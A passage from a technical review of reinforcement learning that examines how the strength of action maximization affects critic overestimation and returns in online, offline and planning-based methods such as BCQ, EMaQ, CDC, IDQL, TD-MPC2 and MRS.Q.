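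A small example shows why strength could help during training and still be useless or harmful afterwards. Suppose an agent can choose among three actions:

| Action | Critic's value | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Current choice | 8 | 8 |
| Overrated action | 10 | 6 |
| Better action | 9 | 9 |

A weak maximizer that searches only near the current choice stays there and earns 8. A strong one picks the overrated action. If the agent is still learning, training on the poor result lowers the critic's value for that action to about 6, and the strong maximizer picks the better action and earns 9 from then on. If learning has stopped, the strong maximizer picks the overrated action every time and earns 6.

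Training with a strong maximizer also removes many of the errors that the same maximizer would find at deployment. The remaining amortization gap is small, and may consist partly of real improvements and partly of errors at actions the agent has rarely tried. More refinement picks up both, which would explain why the returns hardly changed. Errors can still do harm during training, because an action's overestimated value can enter the targets of earlier states before the agent tries the action and corrects the estimate.

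A stronger maximizer does matter at deployment if the actor is stuck far below the maximum, as in the test where Jain and colleagues removed SAVO's additional actors. Marino's 50 gradient steps would probably not help such an actor, because they would keep climbing the same peak. SAVO's gains from adding actors also levelled off as its gap to the maximum shrank, which fits the small effect of a stronger maximizer when the gap is already small.

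SAVO also helped in tasks without artificial restrictions on the actions. It needed fewer interactions than TD3 to learn to open a door, use a hammer or turn a pen with a simulated hand. Jain and colleagues suggest that small differences between actions matter more in these tasks, because they can determine whether the hand grasps, misses or drops an object.

### Strengthening only the training target

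The iterative actor supplied actions for both targets and data collection, so its results don't show where the stronger maximization mattered. *Value Improved Actor Critic Algorithms*, first posted in 2024, uses a stronger maximizer only for the targets. The agent acts with TD3's ordinary actor. For each batch, the algorithm copies the actor, gives the copy several extra gradient steps on the critic, uses the copy's actions in the targets and then discards the copy.

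In ten runs per version on simulated control tasks, returns rose with the number of extra steps. The targets rose too, as expected from a stronger maximizer. Overestimation increased in some tasks, including one where a one-legged robot must stand, but it couldn't account for the gain in the corresponding hopping task. Giving the acting policy more steps on each batch did not effectively speed up learning, perhaps because the actor overfits to the batch. The benefit therefore came from better targets and not simply from more optimization.

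A version that needs less compute changes the critic's loss. Ordinary training penalizes errors in both directions equally. The expectile loss weights errors by $\tau$ when the critic is below its target and by $1-\tau$ when it is above. If two equally common targets are 0 and 10, the best prediction is $10\tau$, which is 5 for ordinary training ($\tau=0.5$), 8 for $\tau=0.8$ and close to 10 as $\tau$ approaches 1. Raising $\tau$ moves the critic towards the value of a more strongly maximizing policy, without an explicit search.

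Returns rose as $\tau$ increased to 0.8 and fell at higher values. This is some of the clearest evidence that a maximizing target can be too weak or too strong, even when the agent keeps collecting data. However, the loss gives more weight to high targets whether they come from better actions or lucky outcomes, so the decline beyond 0.8 may not be entirely due to stronger maximization.

An explicit search, which drew 64 actions from the policy and used the one with the highest critic value in the target, gave similar gains in most tasks, so the improvement doesn't depend on the expectile loss. In most tasks, the expectile version improved returns substantially without increasing overestimation. The pessimism already built into its base algorithms, TD3 and SAC, may have allowed stronger maximization before overestimation became a problem.

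The paper also proves that evaluating a more strongly maximizing policy than the one that acts can still lead to the best policy, provided the acting policy's updates meet certain conditions. The proof covers only problems with finitely many actions and a fixed time limit. It also assumes that every state and action is updated without approximation error, so it doesn't address actions whose values the Q-function overestimates.

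It is less clear how the maximizer's strength should change during training. CAQL's adaptive tolerance makes maximization crude at first, when the critic is least accurate, and more precise later. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does the opposite, moving from maximizing targets towards targets that evaluate the current policy, and also reports better performance. Early maximization may speed up the discovery of good actions, while weaker maximization later limits the bias that would otherwise remain. The two methods differ in too many other ways for their results to show which schedule is better.

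## When no new data arrive, do more candidate actions help or hurt?

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent never tries the overrated actions that its maximizer picks, so it never observes the lower-than-predicted returns that would reduce the critic's values for them. Later searches can pick the same actions again, and the inflated values keep entering the training targets of earlier states.

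Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the underlying problem extrapolation error, meaning that the critic assigns unrealistic values to state-action pairs missing from the dataset. In online training, overestimates can even be useful because they lead the agent to collect data where the critic is wrong.

They demonstrated the problem by training DDPG on the simulated hopper with data that another DDPG agent had collected. One dataset held all of that agent's experience from a million steps with strong exploration noise, and another came from an expert. In another test, both agents trained side by side from the same growing buffer, but only one chose the actions.

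In all three tests, the agent that learned without choosing the actions did much worse than the agent that chose them. The side-by-side test is the strongest evidence because both agents used the same algorithm and data, yet the gap appeared in every run. Only the acting agent's value estimates stayed stable. With expert data, the learner soon switched to actions the expert hadn't taken because the critic extrapolated high values for them, and the critic's estimates diverged. Both agents used the same kind of maximizer, so the gap came from whether an agent could try the actions its own critic favoured.

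### Candidates from a model of the data

Fujimoto's group proposed to limit where the agent searches. Their method, BCQ (batch-constrained deep Q-learning), trains a generative model $G$ to produce actions like those in the dataset for a given state. The model proposes $n$ candidates, and a second network $\xi$ adjusts each of them by at most $\Phi$ in every dimension. The agent takes the adjusted candidate with the highest critic value:

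$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_{a_i+\xi(s,a_i)}Q_\theta\big(s,a_i+\xi(s,a_i)\big),\qquad a_1,\dots,a_n\sim G(s)$$

The adjusting network learns from the critic's gradient, like DDPG's actor, so BCQ combines a search over sampled actions with a small local adjustment toward higher Q-values. With $n=1$ and $\Phi=0$, the agent imitates the data. As $n$ and $\Phi$ grow, BCQ approaches Q-learning over the whole action range. Raising either strengthens the maximizer, but raising $\Phi$ also lets the chosen actions move further from the data.

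BCQ's targets use a weighted average of two critics' values, with a weight of 0.75 on the lower one. If the values are 6 and 10, the target uses 7. This penalizes actions whose two values differ, though less than taking the minimum, as TD3 does.

For small problems whose values fit in a table, Fujimoto and colleagues proved that the restriction can eliminate extrapolation error. They assume a deterministic environment and a dataset in which every recorded next state either ends the episode or has a recorded action. Under these assumptions, Q-learning that maximizes over only the recorded actions converges to the best policy restricted to them. From any state in the dataset, this policy is at least as good as the one that collected the data. In a random environment, exact evaluation may require infinitely many samples. With continuous actions, the generative model can also produce actions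 that aren't in the data.

In simulated control tasks, BCQ was the only method that matched or beat the data-collecting policy every time. It strongly outperformed a noisy demonstrator that had acted randomly 30% of the time, so choosing among candidate actions similar to those in the data can improve on the policy that collected it. Plain imitation did better than BCQ on expert data, where there was little to improve. These comparisons support limiting where the agent searches, but they don't show how many candidates it should draw.

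### The expected maximum

Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu (2020), in *EMaQ*, made the number of candidates the centre of their analysis. They removed BCQ's adjusting network, so only the sampled actions remain. Let $\mu$ be the behavior policy, the one that collected the data. Their method, expected-max Q-learning, replaces the maximum over all actions in the Bellman equation with the expected maximum over $N$ draws from $\mu$:

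$$\mathcal T_\mu^N Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\,\mathbb E_{a_1,\dots,a_N\sim\mu(\cdot|s')}\left[\max_{i\le N}Q(s',a_i)\right]$$

The agent acts by the same rule: it draws $N$ actions and takes the one with the highest value. For a table of exact values, they proved the following:

- Repeating the update from any starting values leads to a unique Q-function $Q_\mu^N$, which is the true Q-function of the policy that takes the best of $N$ draws.
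- With $N=1$, this is the Q-function of the behavior policy itself.
- As $N\to\infty$, it approaches the Q-function of the best policy within the support of $\mu$, meaning the actions that $\mu$ can take. This requires bounded rewards and a probability of optimal actions that stays above some positive number in every state.
- A larger $N$ never lowers $Q_\mu^N$ for any action in the support, so the policy is never worse.

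The last result holds because an extra draw can't lower a maximum. Applying the update for $N+1$ draws to the values for $N$ draws therefore lowers none of them, and neither does repeating it. The repeated updates converge to the values for $N+1$ draws, so these are at least as high as the values for $N$. Since they are true returns and not estimates, higher values mean a better policy.

Suppose there is a single state, where 10% of the actions drawn from the behavior policy earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The best of $N$ draws earns the reward with probability $1-0.9^N$. With $\gamma=0.99$, the policy's value is 10 for one draw, 41 for five, 65 for ten and 99.5 for 50. The highest possible value is 100, so further draws add almost nothing.

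Ghasemipour's group also bounded the loss from using a finite $N$. Let $Q_\mu^*$ be the limit for $N\to\infty$, and let $\Delta(s,N)$ be the gap, measured with $Q_\mu^*$, between the best action in the support and the expected best of $N$ draws. Then

$$\max_{s,a}\left|Q_\mu^N(s,a)-Q_\mu^*(s,a)\right|\le\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\max_s\Delta(s,N).$$

In the one-state example, $\Delta$ is $0.9^N$. For 50 draws the bound is 0.51, which is exactly the loss. The group suggests measuring the difficulty of an offline problem by how fast $\Delta$ falls as $N$ grows. If a few draws usually include a nearly optimal action, the agent needs to change the behavior policy only a little.

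### Imperfect models and critics

The theorems assume exact values and exact draws from the behavior policy. In practice, the agent samples actions from a network that imitates the data and scores them with a learned critic. Ghasemipour and colleagues point out that $N$ then acts as an implicit regularizer. With a smaller $N$, each update is less likely to include an action outside the data whose value the critic overestimates, so these errors affect learning less.

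Suppose that one in 1,000 samples from the model is unlike anything in the dataset, and that the critic's value for such actions is 1 higher than for the best familiar action. A target based on five candidates includes such an action 0.5% of the time, and a target based on 400 does so 33% of the time. Counting only the excess of 1, the average bias per maximization is 0.005 with five candidates and 0.33 with 400. With $\gamma=0.99$ and no new data, these biases accumulate to about 0.5 and 33. As in the earlier example with rare errors, more candidates help until the search regularly finds actions whose values are wrong.

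EMaQ limits such errors by training several critics and using the lowest of their values in the targets. With eight critics and errors of at most $\varepsilon$, the formula from Lan's group gives a target bias of $-0.52\,\gamma\varepsilon$ for five candidate actions and $+0.11\,\gamma\varepsilon$ for 400, with the sign changing at about 160.

### From five to 400 candidates

Ghasemipour's group varied $N$ on D4RL, a public collection of datasets for offline learning. They used three simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker) and four kinds of data for each:

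- random: actions from a random policy;
- medium: actions from a half-trained SAC policy;
- mixed: the replay buffer of that half-trained policy;
- medium-expert: the medium data plus a million transitions from a fully trained policy.

They trained agents with $N$ set to 5, 10, 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400, using eight critics. Each agent used the same $N$ for its targets and for choosing its own actions, so both changed together, and the agents' critics also differed.

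Returns rose with the number of candidate actions, $N$, in one group of settings, as the theorem predicts. On the medium-expert data, they were high for small $N$ and tended to fall as $N$ grew. In the remaining settings, they varied erratically with $N$. Choosing among even five candidates significantly improved on the behavior policy in almost every case. On HalfCheetah with random data, choosing the best of five uniformly random actions raised the return from about 0 to about 2,000.

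The falling curves are unclear evidence that large searches find more errors. On HalfCheetah, a larger $N$ slowed training, and the agents with many candidates were still improving when training ended. On Hopper, increasing the batch size from 100 to 256 largely removed the poor results at high $N$. On Walker, returns rose to a high level during training and then fell very low. That pattern would fit accumulating errors, but BCQ and most versions of BEAR, another offline method, behaved the same way. The group still consider it possible that inaccurate values contribute to the decline. The experiments measured returns, not overestimation, so they can't show whether this is true.

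Softening the maximum helped little. On HalfCheetah, the researchers replaced the highest value in the target with an average that gives more weight to higher values. With medium-expert data, only three of the ten weighting strengths they tried reduced the problem somewhat, and only for $N=25$.

The model that proposes the candidates had a much clearer effect. The main experiments used an autoregressive model, which picks action dimensions one at a time, each based on the earlier ones. Replacing it with a variational autoencoder made returns much lower, and they never rose steadily with $N$. Yet the two models performed almost identically without a critic. An occasional strange action hardly changes a policy's average return, but a search over candidates will select it if the critic overestimates its value.

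In other tasks, a robot arm worked in a kitchen, a four-legged robot crossed mazes, and a simulated hand twirled a pen. The table shows normalized scores for plain imitation and for EMaQ with the best $N$.

| Task | Values of $N$ tried | Best $N$ | Imitation | EMaQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kitchen-complete | 4 to 64 | 64 | 27.2 | 36.9 |
| kitchen-partial | 4 to 64 | 8 | 46.2 | 74.6 |
| kitchen-mixed | 4 to 64 | 8 | 52.5 | 70.8 |
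| antmaze-umaze | 50 to 200 | 100 | 59.0 | 91.0 |
| antmaze-umaze-diverse | 50 to 200 | 50 | 58.8 | 94.0 |
| pen-cloned | 16 to 128 | 128 | 24.5 | 27.9 |

The best number of candidate actions, $N$, varied widely between tasks, even between kitchen tasks that involve the same robot. On two tasks it was the largest value tried, so a larger one might have done better. It is hard to tell from the best $N$ alone how much worse the other values did, and some of these rankings may be due to chance. On four larger mazes, no $N$ produced a return above zero.

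In the two small mazes, BCQ's agents improved almost to EMaQ's level and then deteriorated sharply, while EMaQ, with 50 to 200 candidates, stayed stable through twice as much training. Ghasemipour's group suspect that BCQ's adjusting network caused the decline. If they are right, a small network that climbs the critic's gradient did more harm than a fairly large search restricted to the model's samples.

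An online version of EMaQ, with 200 candidate actions, was competitive with SAC. To collect data, the agent chose the action with the highest sum of the critics' mean value and a bonus for their disagreement. Offline, EMaQ takes the minimum of the critics' values, which penalizes disagreement.

### Candidates from an actor

*Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Fakoor, Mueller and colleagues, 2021) introduces CDC, an algorithm that draws 15 candidate actions per state from a learned actor instead of a model of the data. Because the actor learns to choose actions the critic values highly, its proposals can drift towards actions the critic overrates. Fakoor and colleagues describe a vicious cycle in which a falsely high value for an action outside the data enters a target and raises the critic's values for actions in the data. The critic then extrapolates to even higher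 values outside the data.

CDC adds two penalties. One rewards the actor for giving high probability to the dataset's actions. The other, with weight $\eta$, goes into the critic's loss:

$$\Delta(s,a)=\left[\max_{i\le N}Q_\theta(s,\hat a_i)-Q_\theta(s,a)\right]_+^2$$

Here $a$ is the action in the dataset, the $\hat a_i$ are the actor's candidates, and $[x]_+$ is $x$ if positive and zero otherwise. If the dataset action has value 8 and the best candidate 11, the penalty is 9, and training pushes the two values towards each other. If the best candidate has value 7, there is no penalty.

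Adding candidates therefore has two opposing effects in CDC. It raises the maximum in the targets, but it also helps to find overrated actions and lower their values in the penalty.

Fakoor's group proved that the penalty reduces overestimation under certain assumptions. Define overestimation in a state as the expected maximum of the critic minus the true maximum:

$$\mathrm{OE}=\mathbb E\left[\max_aQ_\theta(s,a)\right]-\max_aQ^*(s,a)$$

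Then there are constants $L_1$ and $L_2$ such that

$$\mathrm{OE}_{\text{CDC}}\le L_1-\eta L_2\le\mathrm{OE}_{\text{baseline}},$$

where the baseline is the same algorithm with $\eta=0$. The proof rests on these assumptions:

- All actions in the state are equally good, the worst case that Thrun and Schwartz studied.
- The action range consists of $m$ regions, and the critic's value is constant within each. The dataset action has a value of its own.
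- The regions' errors are independent and uniform between $-L_1$ and $L_1$, and the dataset action's error is much smaller.
- The actor gives some probability to actions in every region.
- Training first takes a gradient step on the penalty and then computes the maximum for the target.

The step must also be small enough and $m$ large enough. For example, if $L_1=1$, $m=100$, the critic is exact for the dataset action, and the step size times $\eta$ is 0.1, the baseline overestimates by about 0.98 and CDC by at most 0.90.

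The theorem compares a penalty with no penalty and does not vary $N$. The proof also assumes that the search always finds the highest of the $m$ regions, which 15 samples often wouldn't do. Without the penalty, the overestimation grows from $\tfrac{5}{12}L_1$ with two regions towards $L_1$ with many. But all actions are equally good in this setting, so the theorem doesn't show whether a larger search would choose better or worse ones.

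On 32 D4RL tasks, the scores added up to 174 without either penalty, 299 with only the actor's, 556 with only the critic's, and 1,397 with both. All four versions drew 15 candidates and computed targets from four critics, giving extra weight to the lowest value. This much pessimism was not enough to make an unrestrained actor safe.

The results for HalfCheetah suggest that the danger depends on how the data were collected.

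| Source of the data | No penalties | Both penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 32.8 | 27.4 |
| Half-trained policy | 49.5 | 46.1 |
| Replay buffer of the half-trained policy | 22.7 | 44.7 |
| Half-trained and expert policies | 7.1 | 59.6 |
| Expert policy | −1.0 | 82.1 |

Random actions cover the range widely, so the actor finds few unfamiliar ones, and the penalties slightly lower the score. An expert's actions cover much less of the range. But the penalties helped on Hopper and Walker2d even with random data, so coverage isn't the whole explanation. The version with penalties also had two extra weights to tune.

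Someone who must choose $N$ for a fixed dataset can't simply test several values on the real system, and predicted returns may be misleading. Fakoor's group scored 20 policies per task with fitted Q evaluation, which trains a new critic to estimate each policy's return from the same data. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.01 with the true returns, and the correlation was negative in 15 of the 32 tasks. Adding their penalty to the evaluation raised the average to 0.37 and reduced the number of negative correlations to four. The policies differed in their training settings rather than in $N$, but predictions for different values of $N$ could have the same errors.

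### Best of N from a diffusion model

To isolate the effect of $N$, one would keep the critic fixed and vary only the number of candidates at deployment. *IDQL* (Hansen-Estruch, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2023) comes close to this. It trains the critic with an expectile loss on only the actions in the dataset, so the targets involve no search over new actions and the critic's training doesn't depend on $N$.

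The candidates come from a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an action by denoising it in small steps. It can represent several separate groups of actions, whereas a single Gaussian may put most of its probability between them. At deployment, the agent draws $N$ actions from the model and takes the one with the highest critic value.

Hansen-Estruch and colleagues varied $N$ with two network designs for the diffusion model. With a residual network that used layer normalization (which rescales the signals inside the network), more candidates improved the total score on the locomotion tasks and had little effect in the mazes. With a plain network, more candidates lowered the score, especially in the mazes. The critic was trained the same way in both cases, so the model that supplied the candidates determined whether having more of them helped.

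A separate test on two-dimensional data suggests why the scores fell. The plain network produced many samples far from the data. Larger batches and more capacity improved its fit, but many outliers remained. The residual network produced fewer. The researchers warn that the critic may give such outliers falsely high values. That would explain the falling scores, although the experiment that varied $N$ measured only returns. EMaQ's results with two behavior models follow a similar pattern, but in those experiments $N$ also affected the targets.

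With good candidates, taking the highest-valued sample also worked better than choosing among the samples at random with weights based on the critic. The random choice sometimes picked a poor action.

IDQL also succeeded in the larger mazes where EMaQ had scored zero with every $N$, scoring between 64 and 85. Both methods take the best of $N$ samples from a model of the data, so such a search can work in these mazes despite EMaQ's failure. They differ in how they train the critic and in the model that proposes actions, and either difference could explain the gap.

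The table compares sampling candidate actions with Diffusion Q-learning, which trains a diffusion model as the actor to raise the critic's value while staying close to the data. The table gives total scores over nine locomotion and six maze tasks, once with published or freely tuned settings and once with a single setting tuned per group of tasks.

| Method | Locomotion, free tuning | Mazes, free tuning | Locomotion, one setting | Mazes, one setting |
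|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Q-learning | 791 | 419 | 741 | 216 |
| IDQL | 739 | 475 | 712 | 439 |

The trained actor did better at locomotion, perhaps because it can improve on the actions in the data instead of only choosing among similar ones. It did worse in the mazes and lost almost half its score there under limited tuning. The methods also train their critics differently, so these results don't isolate the effect of the maximizer.

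Hansen-Estruch's group then let some agents collect new data in the mazes. In one version, they froze the diffusion model and continued to train only the critic and its state-value network. The score rose from 60 to 88 in one large maze and from 61 to 91 in the other. The diffusion model proposed the same kinds of actions as before, so the agent must have become better at ranking them. QT-Opt's gain from fresh grasps may have a similar cause. New data can correct the critic's overestimates, but they can also reveal good actions that the critic had underrated, and we can't tell from the scores how much each effect contributed.

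## How can one tell that a maximizer is too strong, and what can be changed?

In the earlier Gaussian example, a stronger search found better actions, but overestimation also rose. To tell whether a maximizer is too strong, one must therefore measure both the critic's value and the real return for the same actions, using the same critic throughout.

### Testing a frozen critic

Take a trained critic, freeze its weights, and save a set of simulator states that the agent visits. Let $\pi$ be the policy whose actions appear in the critic's training targets. The test has four steps:

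1. Run the maximizer at low strength in every saved state, and record the critic's value for the action it returns.
2. Reset the simulator to each state, take that action, follow $\pi$ until the episode ends, and add up the discounted rewards.
3. Repeat the second step many times and average the sums. This average, the Monte Carlo return, estimates $Q^\pi(s,\hat a)$.
4. Raise the strength, for example from ten candidate actions to 100, and start again from the same states.

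If the weaker maximizer returns $\hat a_1$ and the stronger one $\hat a_2$, the critic's predicted gain splits into two parts:

$$Q_\theta(s,\hat a_2)-Q_\theta(s,\hat a_1)=\underbrace{Q^\pi(s,\hat a_2)-Q^\pi(s,\hat a_1)}_{\text{real gain}}+\underbrace{b(s,\hat a_2)-b(s,\hat a_1)}_{\text{added overestimation}}$$

Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used simulator resets to check trained critics on 50 state-action pairs, with 100 repeats for each. If single returns have a standard deviation of 10, the standard error is 1 for each pair and 0.14 for the average over all 50.

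The numbers in the next table are invented. They show three critics that look almost the same with ten candidates.

| Candidates | A: critic's value | A: return | B: critic's value | B: return | C: critic's value | C: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 56 | 55 | 56 | 54 | 56 | 54 |
| 100 | 60 | 58 | 60 | 54 | 62 | 49 |
| 1,000 | 63 | 60 | 64 | 54 | 70 | 38 |

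With critic A, a stronger search keeps finding better actions, although overestimation also rises from 0 to 3. With critic B, searching more than ten candidates raises the critic's value estimate but not the return. With critic C, the return falls after ten candidates, so 100 are already too many.

The test changes only one action per state. An agent that uses the stronger maximizer at every step may drift into states where the critic's estimates are poor, so running whole episodes at each strength is also worthwhile.

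A falling return can also mean the search has become too weak. Chang and colleagues describe a chain of states in which one of ten actions leads towards a reward and the other nine to a dead end. Even with a perfect model and perfect values, a random search over 1,000 action sequences finds a good three-step sequence only 63% of the time. For ten steps, the chance is about one in ten million. Looking further ahead weakens this search, so the estimated value of the chosen plan and its return both fall. With critic C, the estimated value rises while the return falls.

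### What other comparisons miss

Comparing the final returns of two trained agents can't separate these effects, because each maximizer has also influenced its agent's data and critic. A stronger maximizer might gain 10 points by choosing better actions but lose 10 because its inflated targets produced a worse critic, leaving the returns equal. Testing each maximizer with each trained critic would help separate the effects.

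Measuring bias at random actions can also mislead. In the earlier example of rare errors, the average error at random actions is only 0.15, but a search over 1,000 candidates almost always picks an action that the critic overrates by 15. The measurement must therefore use the actions the maximizer chooses.

### Where the maximizer acts

The same maximizer can be acceptable at deployment but too strong for computing training targets. With critic B, an agent that searches 1,000 candidates at deployment wastes computation but loses no return. When the same search is used to compute targets, it makes them 8 higher than a search over ten candidates does, even though the actions it finds are no better.

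Data collection can correct the critic's errors only at the actions that the collecting maximizer picks. If a different maximizer picks the actions in the targets, the data may never include those actions, and the critic's errors there would remain.

### TD-MPC2's two maximizers

Agents that plan with a learned model often use one maximizer to collect data and another for the targets. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, trained such an agent on 104 simulated control tasks. It learns a model that predicts rewards and a compressed form $z$ of the next state. At each step, a planner scores sequences of actions by

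$$\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k\hat r_k+\gamma^H Q_\theta\big(z_H,\pi_\phi(z_H)\big),$$

where $\hat r_k$ are the predicted rewards, $z_H$ is the predicted state after $H$ steps and $\pi_\phi$ is a learned actor. The standard planner looks three steps ahead. It runs six rounds of a search similar to CEM, with 512 sequences in each round, 24 of them from the actor. The agent takes only the first action of the resulting plan and then plans again.

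One decision therefore requires about 3,000 sequence evaluations. Planning for every target in a batch of 256 would require almost 800,000, so TD-MPC2 uses the actor's action there instead:

$$y=r+\gamma\min_{i\in\{j,k\}}Q_{\theta_i'}\big(z',\pi_\phi(z')\big)$$

The indices $j$ and $k$ are a random pair from five critics.

Planning a few steps ahead can make the agent less dependent on its critic. *TD-M(PC)$^2$* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts a worst-case bound on the return that a planner loses. If the critic error stays the same and $\gamma=0.99$, the critic's contribution to the bound is about a third as large with three steps as with one. But using two maximizers can increase the critic error.

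The planner chooses the actions stored in the replay buffer, but the targets use the critic's values for the actor's actions. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) calls this mismatch "actor divergence". According to *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025), the actor reaches a local maximum of the critic that is unlikely to be the one the planner reaches, especially in high-dimensional environments. *Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that the critic becomes unreliable at evaluating the planner's actions when they are far from the actor's.

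Lin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small graph that has two end states, one of which has an overestimated value. From its usual start, the planner correctly goes to the other end state and collects a reward of 10, so it never corrects the error. When it starts elsewhere, the error leads it to the wrong end state. A greedy policy would have visited the overestimated state immediately and corrected its value.

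*Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) came close to the frozen-critic test by letting TD-MPC2 agents act through either the actor or the planner. On running tasks with a simulated humanoid and a dog, the planner's predicted gain over the actor's plans grew during training, and the planner earned much higher returns. Both gaps were small on an easier two-legged running task. The planner's search was therefore not too strong for deployment on these tasks. But comparing only two maximizer strengths can't show where the return would start to fall, and some of the planner's advantage may come from the learned model.

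### How much overestimation the mismatch causes

Lin and colleagues compared TD-MPC2's predicted values at the start of an episode with the actor's average return over 100 episodes. The predictions were 15% too high for a hopping robot with four action dimensions and 231% too high for a trotting dog with 36. For two tasks using a humanoid with 61, they were 746% and 2,159% too high. The number of dimensions is probably not the only reason for the larger errors, since the tasks differ in other ways and the same absolute error is a larger percentage of a low return.

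On the humanoid task with the largest error, planning one step ahead instead of three made the error grow almost linearly over two million training steps. With three-step planning, the error grew faster at first but then slowed, and the agent eventually earned a higher return. More planning therefore didn't simply mean more error. The paper also derives a bound on how much the gap between planner and actor can grow from one policy update to the next. With $\gamma=0.99$ and three-step planning, the bound allows growth by a factor of about 66, which is too loose to predict what happens in practice.

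These measurements concern the actor, whereas Chang and colleagues measured overestimation for the policy that collects the data. They took MR.Q, an agent that learns a model only to obtain useful features and acts through an actor, and let TD-MPC2's planner choose its actions instead. The average return fell from 12,939 to 4,544 on HalfCheetah and from 6,039 to 169 on Walker2d, but rose slightly on Ant, from 6,901 to 7,068. They found overestimation on nearly every task they checked, with the least on Ant.

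Inaccurate predictions by the learned model don't explain the harm. MR.Q's model was about as accurate as TD-MPC2's, yet TD-MPC2 did better with the planner than without it on 11 of 12 DeepMind Control tasks. The harm is correlated with overestimation, but poor performance could itself cause some of the overestimation, because it lowers the true return against which the critic's estimates are measured. Experiments that reduce the overestimation directly are stronger evidence.

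### Keeping the actor close to the planner

One remedy is to make the actor choose actions that the data cover. In TD-M(PC)², the version of TD-MPC2 by Lin's group, the actor maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\phi}\left[Q_\theta(s,a)-\alpha\log\pi_\phi(a|s)+\beta\log\mu(a|s)\right],$$

where $\mu$ is the planner's action distribution, stored when the agent collected the data. The last term penalizes actions that the planner was unlikely to take. Here $\beta$ sets the strength of this constraint, not the amount of pessimism.

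The change takes fewer than ten lines of code and no extra computation. It greatly reduced overestimation on all four tasks and more than doubled TD-MPC2's average return on the humanoid with hands. On two tasks, performance hardly changed when the constraint was much weaker. It also hardly changed when the actor only imitated the planner, so the actor didn't need to maximize the critic when a planner was available.

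A constraint that starts too early can trap the agent in poor behaviour, so Lin and colleagues switch it on only after the critic's values have risen, which takes about 100,000 steps on one humanoid task. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* instead keeps the planner close to the actor, but Lin and colleagues argue that this restricts exploration.

Stored plans also become outdated as the critic and model improve. BMPC, the method from Wang's group, trains the actor to imitate the planner and refreshes the plans for 20 stored samples every ten updates. This adds 10% to 20% to training time. The actor performs almost as well as the planner on the DeepMind tasks, so the agent can act without searching.

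Wang and colleagues also tested where the imitating actor helps. Performance on two difficult running tasks didn't improve when the actor only proposed action sequences to the planner, but it did when the actor also supplied the actions for learning values. This supports the view that TD-MPC2's problem was its targets, not a shortage of good proposals. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) lists two more variants of this remedy: BOOM, which combines imitation with maximizing the critic, and PO-MPC, which keeps the actor close to an adaptive summary of the planner's behaviour.

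### More critics and more pessimism

Chang and colleagues made the critic more pessimistic and left the actor unconstrained. Their agent, MRS.Q, adds the planner to MR.Q and uses the minimum of ten critics' estimates, both in the targets and when scoring plans. The table gives average scores after a million steps, with ten runs per task. Gym scores are relative to TD3's, and the others are returns divided by 1,000.

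| Agent | Gym | DeepMind Control | Humanoid, no hands | Humanoid with hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q (no planner) | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with planner | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| TD-M(PC)² | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| BMPC | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| MRS.Q | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

MRS.Q overestimated much less than MR.Q did with the planner. Using two critics instead of ten lowered MRS.Q's score by 0.63 on Gym and 0.40 on the humanoid with hands, but by only 0.04 on DeepMind Control. Since the planner stayed the same, this is good evidence that pessimism can make a strong maximizer useful. Scoring plans with the average of the critics instead of their minimum lowered the Gym score by 0.33, so pessimism in the targets alone wasn't enough.

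Pessimism doesn't explain all the differences. Taking the minimum of ten critics improved TD-MPC2 by at most 0.11 in any column, which leaves it far behind MRS.Q on Gym. The new tests confirm TD-M(PC)²'s large gain on the humanoid with hands, but it did worse than TD-MPC2 on the humanoid without hands and slightly worse on DeepMind Control. Chang and colleagues suspect that imitating the planner is difficult because its choices change quickly during training.

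The extra critics add much less training time than the planner. Training on HalfCheetah took 10 hours for MR.Q, 16 hours for MR.Q with ten critics, and 53 hours for MRS.Q, which also plans. On DeepMind Control, MR.Q, which does no search, scored slightly higher than MRS.Q.

Too much pessimism can also do harm. In the calculation by Lan's group, ten critics with independent errors nearly cancel the bias of a search over 1,000 equally good actions, leaving $+0.05\,\gamma\varepsilon$, but they give a bias of $-0.60\,\gamma\varepsilon$ when there are only five actions. Values that are too low can stop an agent from trying good but unfamiliar actions, and then it never collects the data that would raise those values. Lin and colleagues expect a planner to become too cautious for this reason if training lowers the critic's values for all unfamiliar actions, though they didn't measure this. In the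 tests by Chang's group, doubling the number of critics from ten to 20 changed no average score by more than 0.05, so moderate extra pessimism did little harm there.

### Searching less, or accepting fewer plans

An agent can also limit the search while the critic is inaccurate. CAQL does this by loosening the maximizer's tolerance when the critic's predictions are far from their targets, which saved many gradient steps. But if the predictions and targets are too high by the same amount, the gap between them is small and the search is not limited.

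Tran and Yu (2026), in *Second Thoughts*, keep the full search but don't always use its result. Their agent, SDI, re-scores the chosen plan and the actor's own action sequence with four fresh simulations of each in its learned model. It follows the plan only if

$$\bar G_{\text{plan}}-\bar G_{\text{actor}}>2\,s_{\text{actor}},$$

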